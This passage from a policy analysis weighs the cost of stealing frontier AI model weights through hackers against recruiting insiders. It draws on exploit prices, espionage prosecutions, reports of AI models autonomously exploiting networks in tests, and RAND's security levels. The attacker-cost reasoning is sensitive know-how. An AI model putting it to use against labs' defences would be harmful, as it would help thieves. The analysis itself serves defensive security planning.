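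*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that separates offers from documented sales, estimates that brokers have usually paid sellers 30% to 70% of the maximums they advertise for exploits. It names no author and gets the date of at least one court sentence wrong, so it is more useful for finding other sources than as an authority. Most of the documented sales it lists were for less than the famous offers. The FBI paid the security company Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 to get into one iPhone, and the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team bought Adobe Flash exploits for about $40,000 each. Those sales are old, though, and prices for phone exploits have risen a lot since.

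TrendAI thinks flaws in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network are underpriced for the access they give. It describes them as "affordable enough to burn", meaning a state can use one and accept losing it. TrendAI has an interest in the subject, because it sells protection against such attacks and runs its own programme for buying flaws. But the brokers' own lists also show a large gap between firewall and phone prices.

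### Why states pay less than the market price

RAND warns against judging the cost of an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop. It gives the example of a Chrome flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely, with an estimated price of $500,000. A state that already has the exploit, the servers and the staff pays far less for one more operation. In the formula, the market price is part of F, and anyone who charges all of it to a single theft assumes that n is 1.

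The compilation lists a 2013 budget of $25.1 million for the US National Security Agency's secret purchases of software flaws. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Dividing the budget by the number of operations gives about $109,000 per operation, close to Crowdfense's price for one firewall exploit. The years don't match, and the agency also finds flaws itself, so this figure indicates only the likely scale.

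States can also get flaws without buying them, for example through a reporting rule like China's, described earlier. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said a capable attacker could also hack the channels through which researchers report flaws to software companies. That would provide a continuous supply of new flaws at almost no extra cost.

The marginal cost is still more than zero. Nevo pointed out that the SolarWinds hackers controlled every intrusion by hand, even though one corrupted update had given them access to all their victims. Leaked contracts from the Chinese hacking company i-Soon give an idea of what such work costs. They list $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry and $10,000 to $75,000 for access to an email inbox. These prices are for completed break-ins, so they include the contractor's labour and profit. A frontier lab should be a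 much harder target than an inbox, but even twenty times the ministry price would be about $1.1 million, close to the example's marginal cost.

### What recruits receive

Recruited employees and spies often accept surprisingly small sums. A court ordered Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter manager who spied for Saudi Arabia, to forfeit about $242,000. Moscow paid or promised Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, about $1.4 million for spying intermittently over two decades. Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of conviction and took little beyond expenses. The $1 million that a Russian gang agreed to pay a Tesla employee is at the high end for a single act.

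These cases are known because investigators discovered them, so they may not be typical. They also leave out most of the cost of recruitment. An intelligence service pays officers to find suitable people, travel, build cover stories and make approaches that fail. In the example, a payment of $1 million would be a fifth of the $5 million cost, and doubling the payment would raise the cost per success from $35 million to $40 million.

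Staff at AI labs may want more money than these recruits did, since many are already well paid and would be risking their careers. But the case of Peter Williams shows that a high salary is less protection than one might expect.

### Peter Williams, and an insider who made hacking cheaper

Williams, an Australian who once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds zero-days and builds exploits for Western intelligence agencies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to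 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release.

The sums reported in the Williams case measure different things. Prosecutors said Williams sold the material for up to $4 million, which is roughly what his contracts would have paid him, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, which may be closer to what he received. He admitted causing a loss of $35 million, and prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but the court later set restitution at $10 million.

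Williams therefore agreed to about $500,000 per component, and may have received only about $160,000 for each. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that the broker, Operation Zero, was offering up to $20 million for exploits against phones. These figures don't show whether the broker pays what it advertises, because the Department of Justice does not say which devices the eight components attacked or whether any of them worked without other parts. But Williams told the FBI that two of the eight were worth about $35 million to his employer. Even if he greatly overestimated, the broker paid far less than they were worth.

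Operation Zero could pay so little because Williams hadn't paid to develop what he sold. If buying tools from an insider cut their fixed cost in the example from $10 million to $4 million, hacking would cost $30 million per success even if the attacker used them only once, slightly less than recruiting someone at the lab. The insider who makes a theft of weights affordable might therefore work for a company the lab has never dealt with. Under the definitions used here, the theft would still be a remote intrusion, and vetting the lab's own staff would not have prevented it.

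The broker could also sell the same tools more than once. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Resale spreads the cost over more operations, but each new user raises the chance that somebody discovers the flaw.

Williams's case also shows that a senior insider can escape detection for a long time. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company had Williams oversee its internal investigation. He kept stealing, even while meeting federal agents, and said nothing when the company fired one of his subordinates over the leak.

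Williams had also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, compared with the $1.3 million he had to forfeit. Prosecutors said he stole because he wanted more money and a better lifestyle, while his lawyer and family said he was depressed and had money troubles. His lawyer also argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to do harm, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government.

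### When reuse doesn't make hacking cheaper

Hackers can't reuse a tool indefinitely. Defenders who catch them may recover the exploit and report the flaw, and once the software company has fixed it, the exploit works only on machines that haven't installed the fix. If each use has a probability b of giving the tool away, the tool lasts 1/b uses on average, so the fixed cost per operation, F/n, becomes bF. At a 5% risk, the tools last for twenty operations. In the example, hacking loses its advantage only when the risk reaches 50%. (The cost of replacing the tool is already in bF, so adding it to L as well would count it twice.)

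That probably understates the cost of hacking a frontier lab, where the risk is higher than in the average operation. If the lab monitors its systems closely, a state could lose a tool there that it also needs elsewhere. If the state buys new tools for the lab alone, n is 1 and the full market price applies. This problem doesn't arise with the firewall exploits that TrendAI considers cheap enough to lose.

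A single exploit chain is also unlikely to get hackers from an office computer to the weights. If the tools for the whole route cost three times as much, F rises to $30 million, and hackers have to use the tools six times before hacking costs no more than recruitment.

A lower chance of success matters even more. If tools are used twenty times, hacking in the example becomes more expensive than recruitment once its chance of success falls below about 7%. The first invented comparison gave hackers a 1% chance and an insider 10%. With those chances and the costs above, hacking would cost $250 million per success and recruitment $70 million. Even if the tools were free, hacking would still cost $200 million per success. Exploit prices therefore don't determine which route is cheaper if the lab's internal defences stop nearly every intruder.

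Recruiters face a different problem because staff may report them. Suppose each approach costs $200,000 and, at the rates used earlier for an approach under a false flag, 5% of people agree and 5% report it. A recruiter would then need twenty approaches on average to get one agreement, at a cost of $4 million, and could expect one report. Adding a $1 million payment to the recruit and a $2 million loss from the report gives the $7 million cost per attempt in the table.

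If 2% of people accepted an open approach and 20% reported it, a recruiter would need to make fifty approaches for each person who agreed, and those would lead to ten reports. The cost per attempt would rise to $31 million and the cost per success to $155 million, which is more than twice the cost of hacking with tools used once. These costs would apply only if the recruiter could carry on after every report, which is unlikely at a single lab that has warned its staff. Recruitment is therefore cheap only if recruiters can keep people from reporting them, and public evidence on how often people report is limited.

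Cost also matters more to some attackers than to others. Banerjee guessed that a government might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model. At $100 million, a criminal group could profit if each success cost $35 million, but not if it cost $155 million. RAND estimates that a leading state that treats the weights as a top priority can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. That would cover any figure in the table, and the state could pay for hackers and recruiters at the same time.

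### How AI changes the cost of hacking

AI models can now do some of the work that makes exploits expensive. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one case the model did the kind of work buyers have paid large sums for, combining four flaws into an exploit that escaped the protections of both a browser and the operating system.

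Finding software flaws can be cheap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The flaw only lets an attacker crash a computer, so it would not help anyone steal weights. The article also says that professional contractors checked 198 of the model's findings and gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them. This suggests the model is fairly good at judging which flaws are serious, although a serious flaw can still be hard to exploit.

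The savings may be larger for N-days, flaws that the software company has disclosed and fixed but that remain on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fix helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. Anthropic put the cost at under $2,000 per exploit, for work that had taken experts weeks.

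State hackers were using N-days before these models existed. TrendAI describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access equipment that Ivanti fixed on 11 February 2025 and a hacking group began exploiting in mid-March. A customer who installed the fix within two weeks would have been safe from that group, but two weeks is too long if an attacker needs only hours to build the exploit. This affects labs through their suppliers as well as their own systems, since a lab can't install updates on another company's servers.

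AI can also carry out more of the attack itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises in April 2026. It was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's other range.

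AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Even at $500 an hour, that is only $10,000 of labour, so automating it would barely change the $1 million marginal cost in the example. AI matters more if it lets attackers run hundreds of operations at once or lets people attempt attacks beyond their own skill. Hacktron's researchers used Claude when they broke into OpenAI, but they were already skilled.

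If AI cut the cost of tools to $2 million and the marginal cost to $200,000, and the expected loss from exposure stayed the same, an attempt with tools used only once would cost $3.2 million. At a 20% chance of success, that is $16 million per theft, less than half the cost of recruitment. A state could then build new tools for each lab and still spend less per theft than it would by recruiting insiders. Recruiters would probably save less from AI, since much of their spending goes toward meeting people and gaining their trust.

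However, defenders can use the same models. Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, and it began a programme worth more than $100 million to help secure important software. Each flaw that software companies fix as a result could ruin an exploit that a state has bought. This would reduce n, the number of times hackers can use a tool, while AI also reduced F.

Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) argues that this undermines a market built on exclusive exploits. Many of the best exploit researchers now work for AI companies and help train models, and popular software is an obvious choice for that training. A secret flaw in such software may not stay secret for long. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* agrees that a flaw any user can find with a simple prompt has almost no exclusive value. But AISLE, which sells security products, thinks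 this makes harder discoveries even more valuable.

If AISLE is right, AI will make ordinary exploits cheap while the best ones stay expensive, and an attack on a well-defended lab may need the best ones. Crowdfense's high prices fit this view but don't confirm it, because TrendAI dates them to a programme from 2024, well before Mythos Preview. A price list from late 2026 would be a better test.

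Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerates what Mythos can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is uniquely dangerous, but it is hardly reassuring about the cost of hacking, since an attacker who can't access one model might be able to access the other.

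The test results are a weaker guide to whether AI could steal weights from a frontier lab, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often use. AISI also did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. It said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and planned to build test networks with active defences. In the AI version of the example, hacking stays cheaper than recruitment only if at least one attempt in eleven succeeds. A model that completes 6 of 10 attacks on an undefended network might succeed against a lab far more often than one time in eleven, or it might trigger an alarm on every attempt.

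## How Chinese economic espionage has been carried out

Thefts of American technology for China make up the largest documented set of cases that might resemble a theft of weights. Researchers have collected hundreds of these cases but disagree about the main method. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls hacking China's preferred mode of espionage, while the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) says insiders do the most damage. Both could be right, since the most common method may not be the most damaging. Researchers also count different things when they compile cases.

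### What the collections count

CSIS lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and February 2023. The list leaves out spying on American firms in China, the smuggling of controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the motive, 46% of incidents involved hacking. Chinese government or military employees were directly involved in 49% of incidents, private Chinese citizens in 41%, and people who weren't Chinese in 10%. None of these figures measures the share of incidents that involved insiders, because a private Chinese citizen could be an engineer at the victim company or a hacker in Shanghai.

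The 46% share for hacking may be too low. CSIS also says it found 104 hacking incidents "in the last ten years", which is 46% of 224. If that count leaves out older hacks, such as those on NASA and the Pentagon in 2005 and 2006, the share for the whole period is higher. The shares also change as CSIS adds cases. In CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), an earlier edition with 152 incidents, private Chinese citizens made up 30%.

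Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, keeps another collection, which covers traditional spying, economic espionage, illegal exports and covert political action. In The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018), he described 274 cases worldwide since 2000. Illegal exports, which CSIS leaves out, make up 54% of the cases, and economic espionage makes up 23.5%.

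By 2020 the collection had grown to 595 cases. *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (Eftimiades, 2020) reported that the main method was using company employees to get restricted technology and trade secrets, but gave no percentage for this method or for hacking. "Company employees" may also include people who aren't insiders, such as someone at a Chinese firm who buys a restricted part under a false name. The latest version of the collection has 855 cases. According to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025), the Ministry of State Security was responsible for half of them and the Chinese military for almost 30%.

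Other researchers have studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime whether or not a foreign country benefits. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) covers about 124 prosecutions up to September 2012. In more than 90% of them, the defendant worked for the victim or one of its vendors or contractors. ASIS International's *The Usual Suspects* covers 102 successful prosecutions from 1996 to 2014 and puts the insider share at 83%.

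The Cipher Brief's *Trade Secret Theft Trends* examines only 22 criminal cases, decided between 2010 and 2016. Current employees carried out 55% of the thefts, former employees 27%, and contractors, vendors and remote hackers the rest. Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) is the study with the most cases. It records whom the 276 defendants allegedly stole for, but not how they got the secrets.

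| Collection | Period | Cases | What it includes | Insiders | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2000–2023 | 224 | Reported Chinese spying on the US | No figure | 46% |
| The Diplomat | 2000–2018 | 274 | Chinese spying worldwide, including illegal exports | No figure | No figure |
| Bloomberg Law | 1996–2012 | About 124 | Prosecutions under the Act | Over 90% | No figure |
| ASIS International | 1996–2014 | 102 | Successful trade-secret prosecutions | 83% | No figure |
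| The Cipher Brief | 2010–2016 | 22 | Decided trade-secret cases | At least 82% | Part of the other 18% |
| Kim | 1996–2020 | 190 | Prosecutions under the Act | No figure | No figure |

### Why the shares differ

The high insider shares all come from prosecutions for stealing trade secrets, and most of those insiders don't seem to have worked for a state. Among defendants whose purpose Bloomberg Law could establish, about 70% wanted to start a company or use the secrets in a new job without the new employer's knowledge. Of the defendants Kim studied, 46% allegedly stole for someone in China and 42% for an American person or business.

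The Act has a separate offence for people who intend or know that a theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors used it in nine of the 124 cases. Bloomberg Law argues that this understates foreign involvement, because the link to a government is hard to prove. Investigators also have a reason not to look for a link, since they may have to hand the case over to counterintelligence staff. Even so, the 90% figure describes people prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, most of whom were probably acting for themselves. Groups linked to the Chinese state carried out most of the hacks in the CSIS survey, so the CSIS figure is more relevant for predicting what a state would do.

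The collections also use different units. One CSIS entry describes hackers charged with breaching more than 100 companies and other organisations, while another describes a single engineer who took secrets from Ford. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state runs ten hacking campaigns against 20 companies each and recruits 40 employees at 40 other companies. Hacking accounts for 20% of the operations but 83% of the victims. If prosecutors convict half the employees and none of the hackers, insiders account for all the convictions.

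The CSIS survey lists some incidents more than once. For example, it describes a theft of data about the space shuttle Discovery in the same words under April 2005 and April 2006.

None of the collections has a category for hybrid attacks. CSIS's list of cyber incidents includes the hacking of aerospace companies described earlier but doesn't mention the two employees in Suzhou who allegedly helped. CSIS separately records, outside that list, the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer from the same provincial intelligence bureau. A reader counting these entries would find one hack and one case of human spying, although prosecutors linked Xu to the hack.

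ASIS International classifies each thief by whether they had legitimate access. It therefore counts an executive who used the passwords of 15 employees at a rival firm as an outsider, which fits the definition of remote intrusion used here. But it also counts friends and relatives of employees as outsiders. About five of the 102 cases involve such friends and relatives, and some of the employees may have knowingly helped them. If all of them did, counting these cases as insider theft would raise the insider share from 83% to about 88%, close to Bloomberg Law's figure.

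### What hackers took and what employees took

Hackers have stolen data in quantities that few employees could carry. According to CSIS, Chinese hackers stole records on 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem and on up to 500 million guests of the Starwood hotel chain. They also stole technical files, including 614 GB from a US Navy contractor in 2018, some of it about an anti-ship missile. A 4-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 would take up less than 614 GB.

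In 2006, according to CSIS, Chinese hackers downloaded 10 to 20 TB from the US Defense Department's unclassified network, enough for at least four copies of Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits. This is the best evidence so far that state hackers can move terabytes out of an organisation. But the network was enormous and held no classified data, and CSIS doesn't say how long the download took or how many machines the data came from. A lab can keep its weights in far fewer places and limit what leaves them.

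Hacking has probably become more common since the CSIS survey ended. A speaker in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026) cited CrowdStrike's finding that espionage attacks rose 150% between 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming figures.

Employees mostly took smaller collections of documents, designs and code. An engineer leaving Ford for a Chinese competitor copied about 4,000 documents to an external drive. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, had more than 300,000 pages at his house, but he had first offered to help an institute in China in 1979. In 45% of the thefts in the Cipher Brief's 22 cases, current employees saved files to a USB drive or laptop or emailed them out. Another 27% involved copying documents or carrying them out of the office.

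People can also provide know-how that no single file contains. DuPont kept its process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, secret for more than 50 years, partly by telling most employees only some of the steps. Walter Liew, a California businessman, got around this by hiring several former DuPont employees who each knew part of the process. The Cipher Brief reports that he received $28 million for contracts to design a plant in China. A hacker might have stolen the drawings, but someone would still have had to explain how to run the plant.

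Model weights are more like the hacked files than the pigment process. They can be used without the people who made them, and a lab can't split them up so that each employee remembers only a part, as DuPont did with its process. Buyers of stolen weights need engineers who can run a large model, but the wide use of freely downloadable models suggests that many people outside the original lab can do this. Training techniques are more like DuPont's know-how.

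Source code is probably the best comparison for model weights, because both are files that other people can use. Insiders and hackers have both stolen source code. It was the most common type of secret in Bloomberg Law's study, with 17 cases, and the hackers in Operation Aurora reportedly took code from Google. But far more employees can usually read a company's code than a lab's weights, so the record of employees stealing code probably overstates how easily they could steal weights.

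### The chip industry as a forecast for AI

In March 2024, shortly after prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding, the former US defence official Gregory Allen told Axios he suspected that the next five years for AI companies would look like the previous five in the semiconductor industry (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). He also said that companies that took the problem seriously were still being hacked.

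Most of the chip cases that CSIS describes in any detail involve employees. In 2020 a court convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from two American companies, one of which had employed him. The secrets concerned tiny filters that phones use to separate radio signals. In 2022 an engineer who had spent more than twenty years at Broadcom pleaded guilty to taking secrets about chips for data centres before joining a Chinese start-up. He received eight months in prison.

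The best-known case concerns memory chips made by the American company Micron. CSIS's survey states as fact that three men stole Micron's secrets for China's benefit, but dates the entry to November 2018, when prosecutors announced the charges. Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution* describes a civil suit in which the US government also tried to stop a Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, from exporting chips that allegedly contained the secrets. Jinhua denied wrongdoing, and a federal judge acquitted it of the criminal charges in 2024. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. Some of the survey's other entries may also be based on charges that prosecutors never proved.

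Hackers have targeted the chip industry too. In 2019, researchers exposed a group known as APT41 that had been gathering data from companies in semiconductor manufacturing, machine learning and other fields. CSIS doesn't say what the group obtained from the semiconductor or machine learning companies.

Allen's five years are now a little more than half over. The public cases against people at AI companies resemble the chip cases, because they mostly concern employees accused of taking documents, often on the way to another job. Mint adds that two American companies, OpenAI and Apple, have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files. Of the cases against AI employees described earlier, though, only Ding's has a clear connection to China, and the judge threw out the espionage convictions in that case. Allen seems to have been right about the methods, but the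 public record doesn't yet show Chinese espionage against AI labs on the scale he described for chips.

The comparison is also weaker for weights than for other AI secrets. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone with a chipmaker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas a thief can reuse code quickly. Chip spies therefore have a stronger reason to recruit engineers who can help set up production. Spies who want only the weights need such people less, so they may rely less on employees than chip spies have.

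### Whom prosecutors can reach

The 83% and 90% shares can't be used to measure how often China used insiders, because American police can arrest an engineer in California far more easily than a hacker in China. Seventeen of Kim's 276 defendants were abroad when prosecutors publicly charged them, and their cases had gone no further. All but one of the seventeen were of Chinese descent. Intelligence officers are even harder to bring to court. Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer to face trial in the United States after extradition.

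Prosecutors' priorities also affect the count. *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric* (Dreyfuss and Lobel, 2016) reports only 11 prosecutions in the Act's first five years, and says the number rose as the FBI put more resources into such investigations. By September 2012, fewer than 45% of the country's 94 federal prosecution districts had ever brought a case. Northern California, which includes Silicon Valley, had brought 24, three times as many as any other district. Much of that difference is probably due to the number of technology companies there, but many companies elsewhere must also have lost secrets without a prosecution. Bloomberg Law notes that companies are often reluctant to report thefts because of the publicity.

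Eftimiades found that the spies in 54 of his 274 cases made no real attempt to hide what they were doing, while those in only 27 used sophisticated methods. Even in cases involving the Ministry of State Security, he counted nine with no precautions and eight with sophisticated ones. He thinks the ministry trains and supervises its people poorly. But careful spies are less likely to appear in his collection. Two years later he asked whether his 595 known cases were 90% or 10% of the total, which can't be determined from the data.

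The number of incidents in the CSIS survey grew after 2009, but CSIS says this might reflect more spying, more reporting, or a greater willingness by the US government to name China. The survey omits hacks that nobody has publicly attributed to China, however much the hackers took.

### The dispute over the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets, hacked or spied for China. Critics say it brought weak cases and singled out researchers by origin. The Brennan Center's *National Security & Profiling of Asian Americans* (2023) says it discriminated against Asian American academics, particularly those with family or professional ties to China. According to Kim, most of the charges did not allege an attempt to steal secrets. Many of them accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese positions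 or funding. Kim found that only 3% of cases under the Economic Espionage Act involved secrets from academic or government research institutions.

Kim's study, conducted with the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covers the Act from its start and not just the initiative. He classified defendants by name. Of those with Asian names, 26% were not convicted, or were convicted only of lesser offences such as lying to investigators, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Convicted defendants of Asian descent received an average of 23 months in prison, compared with 12 months for those with Western names. The department also issued press releases about 80% of defendants with Asian names but only 51% of those with Western names, which could distort any collection of cases that relies on public announcements.

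Fang and Li, in *Red Scare*, found a similar pattern in cases up to June 2021. They used an outcome test, which assumes that prosecutors who require equally strong evidence against every group should win about equally often against each. Defendants with Chinese names faced harsher indictments on average, but courts were more likely to dismiss their cases or acquit them. *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, adds that the alleged victims' share prices reacted much less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, possibly because investors thought those thefts less harmful.

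These results are a good reason to suspect bias, but they don't prove it. Cases may be harder to win when much of the evidence is in China, even if prosecutors apply the same standard to everyone. Kim acknowledges that he could not control for the value of the stolen secrets, which affects sentences, and that prosecutors may drop charges for reasons other than innocence. Mulvenon argues in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US* that an earlier version of Kim's study had serious flaws and that the important variable is nationality, not ethnicity.

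CSIS also says that nationality helps predict espionage but ethnicity does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. This supports part of the critics' case, because about half of the defendants of Chinese descent in Kim's data were apparently American citizens, and prosecutors failed to convict 31% of those citizens of anything beyond the same minor offences. Kim assumed that defendants were citizens unless court papers or press releases said otherwise, so the true number may be lower.

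Officials reply that they focus on China because so much of the theft benefits it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Threat Snapshot CCP Espionage, Repression on US Soil Is Growing* (2025) cites FBI figures that about 80% of economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit China, and about 60% of trade-secret cases have some connection to it. When the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced the department's decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

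The FBI's percentages can't settle the argument, because they describe the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, and the critics are questioning those choices. Olsen's statement is more direct, but he was judging his own department. The argument has continued since the initiative ended. Witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese espionage included a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the president of an Asian American civil rights group (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

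The dispute matters less than one might expect for the comparison between insiders and hackers. ASIS International counted only successful prosecutions, so weak cases that collapsed can't explain its 83% insider share. The CSIS survey includes several academics accused of hiding Chinese ties on grant applications, which is hardly espionage in the ordinary sense, but removing ten such entries would raise the hacking share only from 46% to 49%.

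The dispute matters more for how a lab treats its own staff. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Some Trump administration officials consider it a security weakness to employ Chinese nationals. But a lab that watched only those employees would miss many thieves, since 42% of the defendants in Kim's study allegedly stole for Americans. Bloomberg Law advised companies to treat every employee as equally capable of stealing secrets.

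## How security frameworks treat the insider

RAND's 2024 study sets out what a lab should do about the risk that any employee could be a thief, in a long list of defences grouped into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number and any less capable class, so SL3 is meant to stop attackers up to OC3. The study never says whether an insider or a hacker is the likelier thief, but it scores bribery and software flaws on the same scale and sets the level at which a lab should start defending itself against its own staff.

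### How RAND produced its scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Twenty worked in information security: eight at frontier AI companies, six in government and six elsewhere in industry. Ten were AI experts or senior staff who worked, or had worked, at frontier companies. Only two specialised in insider threats. Some of the government interviewees may have known a good deal about recruiting spies, but the group was better placed to judge hacking than insider threats.

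The experts scored 38 attack methods, which came from these interviews and published sources and fall into nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks (such as bugging), physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence. A method made the list if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said they knew of cases that had never become public.

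The experts then estimated how likely each attacker class was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops to debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average.

Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). It also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given the cost and risk, so the score for bribery already accounts for the chance that an employee reports the attempt.

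### Bribery and zero-days compared

The table gives RAND's scores for all five human-intelligence methods and four of the hacking methods.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure through investors or partners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
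| Access that the organisation's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ready access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For OC3 attackers, such as crime syndicates, bribing an employee and using a single zero-day have the same score, equivalent to a 60–80% chance. OC4 attackers score slightly higher with the zero-day, and OC5 attackers score 5 for everything in the table. No class scores higher with bribery than with a single zero-day, and tricking staff scores at least as high as either.

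If the scores favour one route, then, it is hacking, but not by much. The one-point gap at OC4 could mean 79% against 81%. The experts also gave very varied answers about human intelligence, while they mostly agreed about hacking. (Ready access to many zero-days was an exception.)

A frontier lab can't treat these scores as its own odds, because they assume only basic defences, equivalent to SL1. An SL1 company normally installs software updates within two weeks. At SL3, staff devices must have critical security updates within two days. A lab that updates quickly and exposes few systems to the internet would lower the hacking scores, but the bribery score might hardly change. If the lab also stopped most employees from copying the weights, bribery would become less useful too. Either hacking or bribery could score higher, depending on which defences the lab had built.

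The scores also treat all successes as equal, because any step towards the weights counts as one. Hacking into a useful server would count the same as bribing an engineer who can already read the weights, although the bribe gets the attacker much further. This is a good reason to think bribery matters more than its score suggests.

The human-intelligence scores are also about outsiders who recruit or place an insider, not about what an insider can do alone. OC3 includes people with few resources but significant access, such as a senior member of the research team. If that researcher decides to take the weights without any encouragement, bribe or threat, none of the five human-intelligence methods describes the theft.

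Finally, the scores date from 2024. RAND put an asterisk beside methods it thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and the AI-specific attacks. It did not put one beside zero-days, which AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now find and exploit, so the score of 2 for a lone professional hacker using zero-days is probably now too low.

### Why insiders first appear at SL3

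RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers scored above 1 for the method it guards against. Bribery and extortion score 1 for OC1 and OC2, so defences against them start at SL3. Pressure through investors first scores above 1 at OC4, and RAND tells labs to vet their investors at SL4. This rule explains the main pattern, though the experts' advice could override it.

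The rule makes sense for attackers who would have to recruit an insider, since a lone hacker with $10,000 and a few weeks is unlikely to bribe anyone at a lab. But an employee with a grievance can act without being recruited. The study acknowledges that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders even though they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A lab could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against its own staff. This is a practical concern because Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were still moving from SL2 to SL3.

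Some SL2 measures make theft by an insider harder. The lab keeps weights on servers and off laptops, searches its network for stray copies, and records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. However, the entire relevant development team may still have access to the weights. These measures would do more to help investigators identify a thief afterwards than to prevent the theft.

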